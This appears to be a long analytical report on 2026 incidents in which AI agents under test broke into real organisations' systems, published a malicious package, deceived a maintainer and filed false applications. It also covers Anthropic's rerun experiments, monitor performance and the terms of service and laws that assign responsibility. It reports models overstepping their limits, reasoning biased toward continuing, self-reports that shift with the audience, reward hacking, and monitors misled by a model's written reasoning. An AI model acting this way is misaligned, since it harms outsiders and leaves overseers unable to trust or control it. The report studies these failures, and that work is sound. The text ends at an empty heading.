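Opus 4.7 saw that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the model could reach the site from the test network and the name matched. Anthropic later questioned the model at points during the attack. The model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

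The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Early on, Mythos 5 nearly realized that it was using the real internet. It wrote that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. It had earlier looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an account, which would have made most human contestants wonder whether the exercise was really a simulation.

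In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model), and wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped. By 31 August it had changed its position and described the incidents as "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

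In September Anthropic identified the two issues as biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working at the task even when this could lead to harm. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. For a company in that position, a finding that a misconfigured test was at fault is less damaging than a finding that its product was. The September account goes against Anthropic's interest, which is a reason to trust it more than the July one. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access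 to investigate.

### Rerunning the incidents with the evidence changed

Anthropic's change of view rests largely on an experiment in which researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed part of what the model had just read, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this many times for each change, while another AI model counted how often the harmful action followed. Since every rerun started from the same history, a difference between the rates can be attributed to the change.

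For Opus 4.7 the researchers added either a sign that the company was real or a sign that the attack was unauthorised.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
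| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, since the model already believed it was. The notice reduced contact with the company from about 69% of reruns to 23%, and the operator's note ended it. So this model's conduct depended on whether it seemed to have permission, but it questioned ownership or authorisation on its own in only 1.5% of reruns.

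Mythos 5 behaved differently. The researchers went back to the moment before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. The rate for that route fell to zero only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

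The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% during the incident. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. But the original ignored the question for only 27% of the evidence and described another 72% as part of the simulation.

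The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it was close to a fluke. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. The model stopped every time when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic also offered the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, as the designers of the original exercise could have done. With that option, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

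Instructions also became less effective after a few turns. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% after three more turns. This is worrying for anyone who relies on an instruction at the start of a long task.

In a rerun, the model starts with everything it did before the cut and may simply be continuing in the same direction, so Anthropic also built scenarios from scratch, with simulated systems and a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

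These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The program that ran the scenarios was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often such impossible tasks arise in practice. The newer models also did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. The figures do not show steady improvement either. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models, although Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models closely.

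Anthropic does know of one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. Its staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. Its safety tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between training runs, so the company was hardly ignoring a clear danger. But it was Anthropic that chose how readily the model would give up, and no operator could have made that choice.

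### What "reckless" can and cannot mean

The reruns show that a model's stated belief is weak evidence of its actual state of mind. Mythos 5 could write that a target might be real and still attack it at the same rate as before. What it wrote also depended on who it was told would read it. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers said that its operators would not read the answer. The evidence is even weaker for AISI's agents because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, the institute had only the providers' summaries of the agents' reasoning.

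Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest when it described its surroundings as simulated. In 19% of the steps where it did so, tools that try to read a model's internal states picked up a sign that the surroundings were real. But such tools can give false results, and Anthropic calls the finding inconclusive. Another possible explanation is that models do much of their training in simulations, so they may lean towards that answer whenever they are unsure. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

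In law, "reckless" usually means that a person was aware of the risk. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep going even when harm could result, which can be observed without settling what the model was aware of. The finding therefore doesn't by itself prove a guilty mind in court, and a model couldn't be convicted anyway because it is not a legal person. Lowenstein Sandler says, more cautiously, that whether an agent understood that it was acting on real systems may affect what investigators think people should have foreseen, but "does not by itself resolve any legal intent standard".

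Calling a model reckless is more like calling a dog vicious, which describes what the dog tends to do and matters legally because of what the owner knew. Before these incidents, Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in the documents it publishes with new models. Since September 2026, it can hardly claim surprise if Mythos 5 harms an outsider by persisting with an impossible task. A customer who has read the same findings is in a similar position, though with much less power to change the model.

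In the invented sales firm example, the agent opened a partner's customer database with a password from a shared file. If its log read, "The password is in our shared file, so we have access," that sentence would repeat Opus 4.7's mistake of assuming that whatever one can reach is permitted. The log entry would be poor evidence of what the agent believed and no evidence of what anyone at the firm believed. It would be more useful to rerun the agent from that point with one added line saying that the database belongs to the partner and the firm has no permission to open it. If the agent then stopped, that line might have saved the partner $40,000, and the firm would have to explain why nobody wrote it. If the agent opened the database anyway, the provider would have more to explain.

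## What terms of service can and cannot assign

If a user has already promised to answer for whatever an agent does, the agent's beliefs and the user's intentions matter less. Such promises are common. Someone who rents a car, for example, usually agrees to pay for damage to it, up to some limit, even if a stranger dents it overnight in a car park. The rental company doesn't have to show that the customer drove badly, because the agreement settled who would bear the loss.

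Such a promise works only between the people who made it. If the rented car rolls into a neighbour's fence, the neighbour can't sue on the rental agreement and needs some other ground for a claim.

### What users have promised

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for everything they submit and for all "Actions", meaning things the service does "on your behalf", such as operating software, "based on your Inputs". Users also guarantee that "directing Claude to take Actions" will not break the law or Anthropic's policies. This guarantee is narrower because it covers only what the user directs. If a user asks for a list of customers and the agent breaks into a system to get it, the user probably hasn't breached the guarantee, but may still be responsible for the break-in under the broader clause. Users also accept that Actions may not "operate as you intended"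 and that they should not rely on them without checking, which is difficult when the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email.

OpenAI's service terms have a section on "dots", its personal agents, and related features. Under it, the user decides what "access, authority, and instructions" to give the agents and is responsible for what they do "on your behalf". The user must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, and watch any account they can spend from. ConductAtlas (2026) dates these duties to 30 September 2026. OpenAI's older guidance for ChatGPT agent has no clause on who is responsible for the agent's acts.

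Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Its five original rules made the agents responsible for what they posted and required their owners only to monitor them, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Making agents responsible was useless to anyone with a claim, because an agent owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. Meta bought the site in March 2026 and replaced the rules within days, a change Digital Today also reported. Users now agree that they are "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions" of those agents.

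Under the terms of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet made by Consensys, users who give an AI agent their login credentials remain "fully responsible for all actions taken by such AI Agent using those Credentials". The clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions* (2026), also requires them to monitor the agent and revoke its permissions when necessary.

Moltbook's clause is the broadest of the four because responsibility depends only on whose agent acted. MetaMask's is the easiest to justify, since the user handed over the keys to their own money and knew what access they gave. Similar wording would fit the invented sales firm poorly, because its agent found the partner's password in a shared file and it is doubtful whether anyone "provided" it.

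### Attribution, limits on liability, and indemnity

Terms like these can have three separate effects. Attribution treats the agent's act as the user's own, so the provider can, for instance, suspend the user's account for breaching the usage policy. A limit on liability caps what the provider owes the user. An indemnity requires the user to cover the provider's losses when a third party makes a claim against the provider.

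| Terms | Most the provider will owe the user | Does the user indemnify the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general version | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Yes, including private individuals |
| Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater, with exceptions | No such clause |
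| OpenAI, version for users outside Europe | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Only businesses and organisations |

Suppose an agent destroys files that would cost its user $10,000 to replace, and the user pays $20 a month. The most the user could recover is $120 under Anthropic's general cap and $240 under OpenAI's. The user may recover even less, because Anthropic's general terms exclude liability for both direct and indirect losses, as far as the law allows, and OpenAI's exclude a list of losses that includes lost data.

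The cap doesn't bind outsiders, because they never agreed to it. If an outsider wins 40,000 dollars from the provider in court, the provider owes all of it. The provider may then use the indemnity to recover that amount and its lawyers' fees from the user. Anthropic's clause covers claims related to the "use of" its services or the Actions, whether or not the user did anything wrong. But California law governs these terms, and courts there usually require very clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's active negligence. Even if the indemnity applies, a user with 500 dollars in the bank can't cover a 40,000-dollar judgment.

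### When the agent clicks "accept"

The sites that agents visit have terms too, and the user may never see them. In the United States, an agent can sometimes accept them on the user's behalf. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent is a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. The drafters were thinking of examples like a computer that reorders stock when supplies run low, but the definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents.

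So a user can't escape a contract merely because a machine clicked the button. That doesn't settle whether the click counts as the user's. The federal E-SIGN Act, which also gives legal force to electronic contracts, protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that neither Act replaces the ordinary law on how people form contracts.

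UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, and trace the intention behind a contract to the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer finds it unclear how this applies to AI agents, because one company programs the agent and somebody else uses it, and the two may want different things. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

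If the sales firm had told its agent to open an account with the directory, the firm would almost certainly be bound by the terms the agent accepted. If the agent instead opened the account on its own initiative to get past the rate limit, the directory could argue that the firm is still bound because it chose a tool that opens accounts without asking. This is a good argument if opening accounts is an ordinary step in finding customers, but a much weaker one if the agent used a made-up identity to open the account.

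*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned of the law firm Fenwick, warns that if an agent can't bind its user to a site's terms, the site may go after the agent's developer for unauthorised access. It suggests that developers build agents that stop and show the terms to a person, or at least record which terms they accepted. A record would not prove that the user agreed, but it would help prevent disputes about what the agent accepted.

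UETA also has a rule on mistakes. According to the official comment, it covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page. If the shopper's own agent orders 100 instead of 10, the general law of mistake applies, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly, as letting people out of purchases made by their agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

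### When nobody clicks anything

Many sites put a link to their terms at the bottom of the page and treat every visitor as having agreed. American lawyers call this "browsewrap", and courts are sceptical of it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the court held that people who downloaded free software had not agreed to terms that came into view only if they scrolled past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the link was on every page of the shop's site and close to the checkout buttons, but the court held that this was not enough without some act showing agreement or proof that the customer knew of the terms. An English court had applied the same idea in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971). A driver took a ticket from a machine at a car park, and the court refused to hold him to conditions posted inside because he had learned of them too late.

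A visitor who does know the terms has a weaker defense. *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) closely resembles the invented case. Verio used a program to collect the contact details of people who had just registered web addresses, so it could sell them its services. Register.com, which ran the database, sent each reply with terms that forbade using the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms and that they arrived only after the data. The court held that this might excuse somebody who requested data once, but not a company that came back every day knowing the terms.

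Verio's staff knew about the terms. With an AI agent, perhaps only the agent has read them. Its log may contain the full text, which is better evidence than one usually has of what a human visitor saw, but it doesn't show that anyone at the firm knew the terms. The law generally treats an employer as knowing what an employee learned on the job. Whether this applies to software depends on how far the law treats an agent like an employee. The question is simpler once the site complains to the firm in writing. If the firm then lets the agent continue, its position looks very much like Verio's.

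If neither the agent nor anyone behind it had notice of the terms, there is no contract. The terms may still matter under the law on unauthorised access, as a sign of whom the site allows in.

### GitHub's finding

GitHub confirmed that agents in AISI's July test had violated its terms. For that to be a breach of contract, somebody must have made the contract, and AISI names no one as the party in breach.

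The agent can't be the party bound by GitHub's terms, and Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5, didn't operate the accounts. That leaves AISI, if opening an account counts as accepting the terms and the agent's acceptance counts as AISI's. AISI could object that it gave the agent internet access to download tools, not to open accounts. GitHub could answer that AISI chose to run a persistent agent on the open internet without telling it what to leave alone. GitHub's position seems fairer, but no court has ruled on it.

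Just as a council needs a rule on whether a car's owner or its driver pays a parking fine, websites need a rule on who is responsible when an AI agent violates their terms, and nobody has settled one yet. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract "may be the most immediate legal hook" against an agent's violation. It is probably the easiest claim to state, but proving it would require establishing who was bound by the terms.

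GitHub suspended the account, worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind, and notified the users the agent had dealt with. It didn't need to prove a contract to do any of this. To claim damages for breach, it would have to prove both a contract and a loss, and AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had no contract with AISI.

### Do the terms settle the matter?

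Someone who thinks that terms of service already answer the question of responsibility could argue as follows:

1. The user agreed to the terms.
2. The responsibility clause covers acts that the user didn't ask for.
3. The clause is enforceable.
4. The person harmed can rely on it.

If all four are true, the user pays and there is little left to discuss.

Agreement is usually the easiest to establish, because people who sign up for an agent must normally accept the provider's terms. But someone who uses an agent inside another company's product may have accepted only that company's terms. Moltbook admits users from the age of 13, and in most American states minors can cancel most contracts they make, so a 13-year-old's promise to be solely responsible for an agent would be hard to enforce. Terms also change after people have joined. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially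 harm users, but other changes apply as soon as it posts them.

Coverage is less certain, because "on your behalf" can mean "for your benefit" or "with your authority". The sales firm's agent opened the partner's database to find customers for the firm, so it acted for the firm's benefit, but nobody at the firm had authorised the act or had any right to. Courts usually read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it, which favours the firm. But a user who has accepted that Actions may not work as intended can hardly claim that the clause covers only intended ones. The broader reading, "for your benefit", is therefore probably the better one for Anthropic's terms. Moltbook's wording avoids this ambiguity.

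Enforceability depends heavily on who the user is and where they live. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which is roughly one that is grossly one-sided and was imposed by the stronger party. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers which put all responsibility on users may be unenforceable under this doctrine. A user could point out that they had no chance to negotiate, cannot inspect the model, and must answer for behaviour that its maker doesn't fully understand either. The provider would answer that the user could have limited the agent's access or not used it. Courts seldom release businesses from such terms, and they may well uphold a responsibility clause while striking out an extreme indemnity.

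European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has much the same test. These rules seem to have had some effect on the companies' terms. The European version of Anthropic's terms keeps the clause on Actions but omits the general indemnity. It also preserves the consumer's right to a service of satisfactory quality and places no limit on liability for fraud or for death or injury caused by negligence, but Anthropic may still hold a user responsible for its losses after a material breach. In its separate *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care", according to its *Terms of Use updates*. This consumer law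 offers little protection to a firm of 12 people that uses an agent to find customers.

The argument fails most clearly at its last step, because the person harmed has usually signed nothing, and a clause that makes the user responsible to Anthropic or Meta doesn't make the user responsible to anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI do let some outsiders rely on their terms' limits on liability, but these are the companies' own suppliers, licensors and similar partners. This protects companies that might face a claim but doesn't help the person harmed bring one.

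For the same reason, the terms can't take away the rights of the person harmed. If a Moltbook agent defames a stranger, the word "solely" doesn't stop the stranger from suing Meta. Meta might win on other grounds, but the user's promise can't release Meta from the stranger's claim.

### The reply that the user chose all this

A defender of the clauses can say that this is too legalistic. The user chose the task, decided what the agent could reach, picked the product, and expected to profit from the result, while the person harmed chose none of it. OpenAI's clause on dots opens with this point, that the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give. It seems right that a user who wanted 20 sales meetings should pay, rather than a stranger who wanted an ordinary working day.

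The reply is strong where the user could see the risk and act on it. The sales firm, for example, could have limited the number of emails with one sentence. The reply is weaker where the harm came from something only the provider controlled. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained on exercises in giving up, which no customer could have known or changed. A clause that covers "all Actions" assigns both kinds of harm to the user.

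The reply also proves less about terms of service than it seems to. If the user ought to pay because they chose the task and what the agent could access, they ought to pay whether or not they agreed to any terms. That is a reason for the law to impose a duty on users, and it would apply equally to someone who ran a free model on their own computer without such terms.

### What the terms give each person harmed

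In the invented case, no terms entitle the 4,000 people who received emails to any money. The directory has a better claim, but only if its terms bind the firm. If somebody at the firm had opened an account, the directory could sue for breach of contract and try to recover the 7,000 dollars it spent on its response. If only the agent had opened one, the directory would have to show that the agent's acceptance counted as the firm's. If nobody had, the directory would need to prove that the firm had notice of the terms. The rate limit helps a little, but a "too many requests" message is only an instruction to slow down and doesn't show that copying is forbidden. The directory's case would be much stronger if that message had linked to the terms and the agent had carried on after reading them.

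The people whose profiles the agent copied may have a contract with the directory, and the partner's customers probably have one with the partner. Those contracts might include promises to keep data safe, but any claim under them would be against the directory or the partner, which are victims themselves, and not against the firm.

The partner spent 40,000 dollars and can't recover any of it under anyone's terms. Its agreement with the firm, if there is one, doesn't cover the database, and the firm's promises to the provider don't extend to the partner. The partner could sue the provider instead, and the provider might then claim the money from the firm under an indemnity. But the partner would first have to win on some ground outside all of these contracts. Of the 47,000 dollars that the agent cost the two organisations, they could recover at most 7,000 under the terms.

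## What providers can do when the model itself breaks the rules

Provider enforcement means the measures a provider takes on its own authority, without waiting for anyone to sue, when someone uses its model to break the usage policy or when the model breaks a rule unasked. The provider can sanction an account by warning the customer, limiting how much the account can do, suspending it or terminating it. It can also correct the model or the product by blocking an action, restricting what the agent can access, retraining the model or withdrawing it.

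### Why banning the customer often changes nothing

Account sanctions suit people who misuse a model on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese hacking operation had used Claude, and it banned the accounts it had identified. An Anthropic investigator told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely on the model to refuse, because people can trick any model into ignoring its safety training. The company also runs filters that detect suspicious activity, and its staff read many prompts together, since a single request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from an attacker or a defender. A ban makes such an attacker lose time and money, and it serves as a warning to others considering the same.

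Banning customers does much less when they didn't choose the violation. Suppose 50,000 businesses each give an agent one sales task a month, and in one task out of 500 the agent opens a database it has no right to open. That makes 100 intrusions a month. If the provider bans those 100 customers, who behaved just like the others and were unlucky, the remaining 49,900 customers' agents will open about 100 more databases the next month. A change to the model that halved the rate would prevent 50 intrusions every month.

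Fear of a ban might make the remaining customers more careful about things they can control, such as keeping passwords out of files that the agent reads. But they can't change how readily the model gives up on a blocked task. Fear also makes people keep quiet. The founder of PocketOS published a detailed description of how an agent deleted his company's database, and he might not have done so if he had expected to be banned over the incident.

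A sanction still makes sense in some cases. One is when the customer has already been warned. If the provider tells the invented sales firm about its agent's 4,000 emails, and the firm repeats the request the next week without setting a limit, the next 4,000 are no longer a surprise. Another is when the customer gives an agent access that the task doesn't need, such as the payroll password for an agent that books meeting rooms. A provider may also suspend an account just to stop an agent that is still sending messages, rather than to punish the customer, and restore the account once somebody has found the cause.

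Some products warn the user directly. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model checks proposed actions and denies the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, after three denials in a row, the user sees a dialog where they can approve the action. A user who approves it has chosen to allow it, so the agent is no longer acting unprompted. Records of these approvals also make it harder for spammers to claim that the agent acted on its own.

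A provider can correct a model without finding anyone at fault, but doing so is expensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two corrections the company made during training. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. This was a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to fool the process that grades it and neglects the task. In April the company stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as defective. Even so, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed exercises stayed in use too long.

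Correcting a model can take weeks of work and make the product more annoying for customers who never had any trouble, while banning a user loses the provider one subscription. Providers therefore have an ongoing incentive to treat a fault in the model as misconduct by a user.

### Months before anyone noticed

A provider can correct only what it knows about, and Anthropic learned of several violations long after they happened.

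| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Three other models attacked three organisations during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still unreached on 30 July |
| A test model filed visa applications with the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
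| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October |

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates for the visa applications and adds that the department processed none of them. The dates for the tip come from Bot Mutiny, which found that accounts differ by a day on when the police heard. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, but the company then took another nine or ten days to tell the police. It says it did so as soon as its technical review was complete. In July it had taken no more than three days to tell Irregular, the firm that built the tests, and the organisations it could reach.

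The people affected seldom discover a violation first. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything, and the police didn't know about the tip until the company called. There are exceptions. The operator of the link-shortening service complained to Anthropic, and PyPI's automatic security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, though without detecting that an AI model had written it. Like Anthropic, Google was slow to disclose a violation. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Google says that the model stopped each time.

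Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and began to review 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents within a day but missed a set of transcripts that did involve internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for outside investigators, and they included the January intrusion.

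It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins but less so about smaller violations, since the police tip came to light almost three weeks after the company published the result.

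The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* draws attention to a weakness in reporting rules. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. But such duties begin when a company knows of an incident. Finding incidents is expensive, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. Soon after OpenAI made its request, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. Reporting rules would be more effective if they also required companies to search for incidents, or at least to keep the records that a search needs.

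### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The filters against hacking look for users who want to harm others. Auto mode looks for harmful model actions that the user may not have wanted. An "offline" monitor reads transcripts afterwards. A blocking monitor, built after the incidents, stops a model that tries to leave its test environment.

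| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking by users | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | Missed it | Caught it | Caught it |
| New blocking monitor | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

The top row is less impressive than it looks. The filters were already reacting to the instructions, probably because these announced a hacking exercise. When the researchers scored only what the models did, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. However, a request for 20 sales meetings contains nothing suspicious, and an agent that reads a shared file and types in a password isn't using any hacking technique. Auto mode seems to be better protection in such cases,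 because it is meant to compare the action with what the user would expect.

But auto mode has gaps. It denied few of the research model's actions, perhaps because the record looked like an ordinary exercise and auto mode's instructions told it not to block such exercises. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route and was denied again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 eventually.

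The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed the intrusion if the model had not written about the harm. A provider would do well to run the monitor both with and without the model's reasoning.

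The new blocking monitor has passed an easy test so far, because it caught incidents that Anthropic had in mind when building it. The tools announced in the company's October report had a similarly easy test, and blocked every case in that report. Neither result is much evidence of how these systems would handle a kind of violation that nobody has seen yet.

### When the provider is its own customer

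In the October cases, there was no outside customer for Anthropic to warn or whose account it could close. A customer whose agent had filed 20 visa applications under false pretences could expect at least a suspension, but when the provider itself is running the agent, it has to decide on any suspension itself.

Both companies did impose something like a suspension on themselves. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted the riskier training exercises for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also quarantined the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion and held back its largest planned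 training run while it checked its safeguards. These measures delayed work at companies that are racing each other, but each company decided how long its own suspension should last.

Anthropic admits that before July it mostly checked a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Its new blocking monitor stops an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual hacking filters must now confirm that an exercise can be solved and say which systems are off limits. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description stops making sense if the model turns out to have access. At the end of August, the company was still writing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without those filters.

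These measures were better suited to the July incidents than to the ones that followed. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, when Anthropic was putting the measures in place. In October, it cut live internet access for all its internal tests, which is crude but doesn't require anyone to guess what the model will try next.

Providers can let outside investigators examine an incident. METR, an independent evaluator, had published a review of OpenAI's incident by 1 September, according to ITPro. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as it needed.

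The value of such a review depends on its terms, which differed in two other METR reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help competitors, is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

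**Congress.** US Representative Greg Casar of Texas led a letter with questions to Anthropic on 10 August and found the reply insufficient. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or who was responsible for reviewing network logs. He also objected that, because Anthropic withheld the logs, outsiders could not check its claim that the usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. A week later Anthropic published its longer assessment and the full Mythos 5 transcript, which met part of the complaint. A letter from a member of Congress can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, can't legally compel it to answer.

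**The White House.** The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October it told all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and to remedy any harm, a process it called "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the companies but no statute. President Trump has called his accord with AI leaders "morally binding", but courts do not enforce purely moral obligations.

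The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build a system through which companies report incidents, and that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. This fits the administration's preference for lawsuits over regulation, which *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes. The threat of lawsuits has some force because one of the group's leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Reporting incidents "immediately" would have shortened the wait in Philadelphia by about nine days if the clock starts when a company finds an incident, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before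 that.

The **AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the version that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. Companies would have to be able to suspend risky accounts and shut a model down completely, so the bill covers both sanctions and corrections. They would also have to report certain incidents and preserve records for investigators.

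The bill would generally apply to systems that took more than 100 million dollars of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least 500 million dollars a year from them. Violations could cost up to 2 million dollars a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to 20 million. The 2 million dollar maximum is more than the smallest covered company would earn from its models in a day (about 1.4 million). But the emergency orders are for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and a false tip, 4,000 unwanted emails or one opened customer database would fall far short of that. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

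### Agents that no provider can switch off

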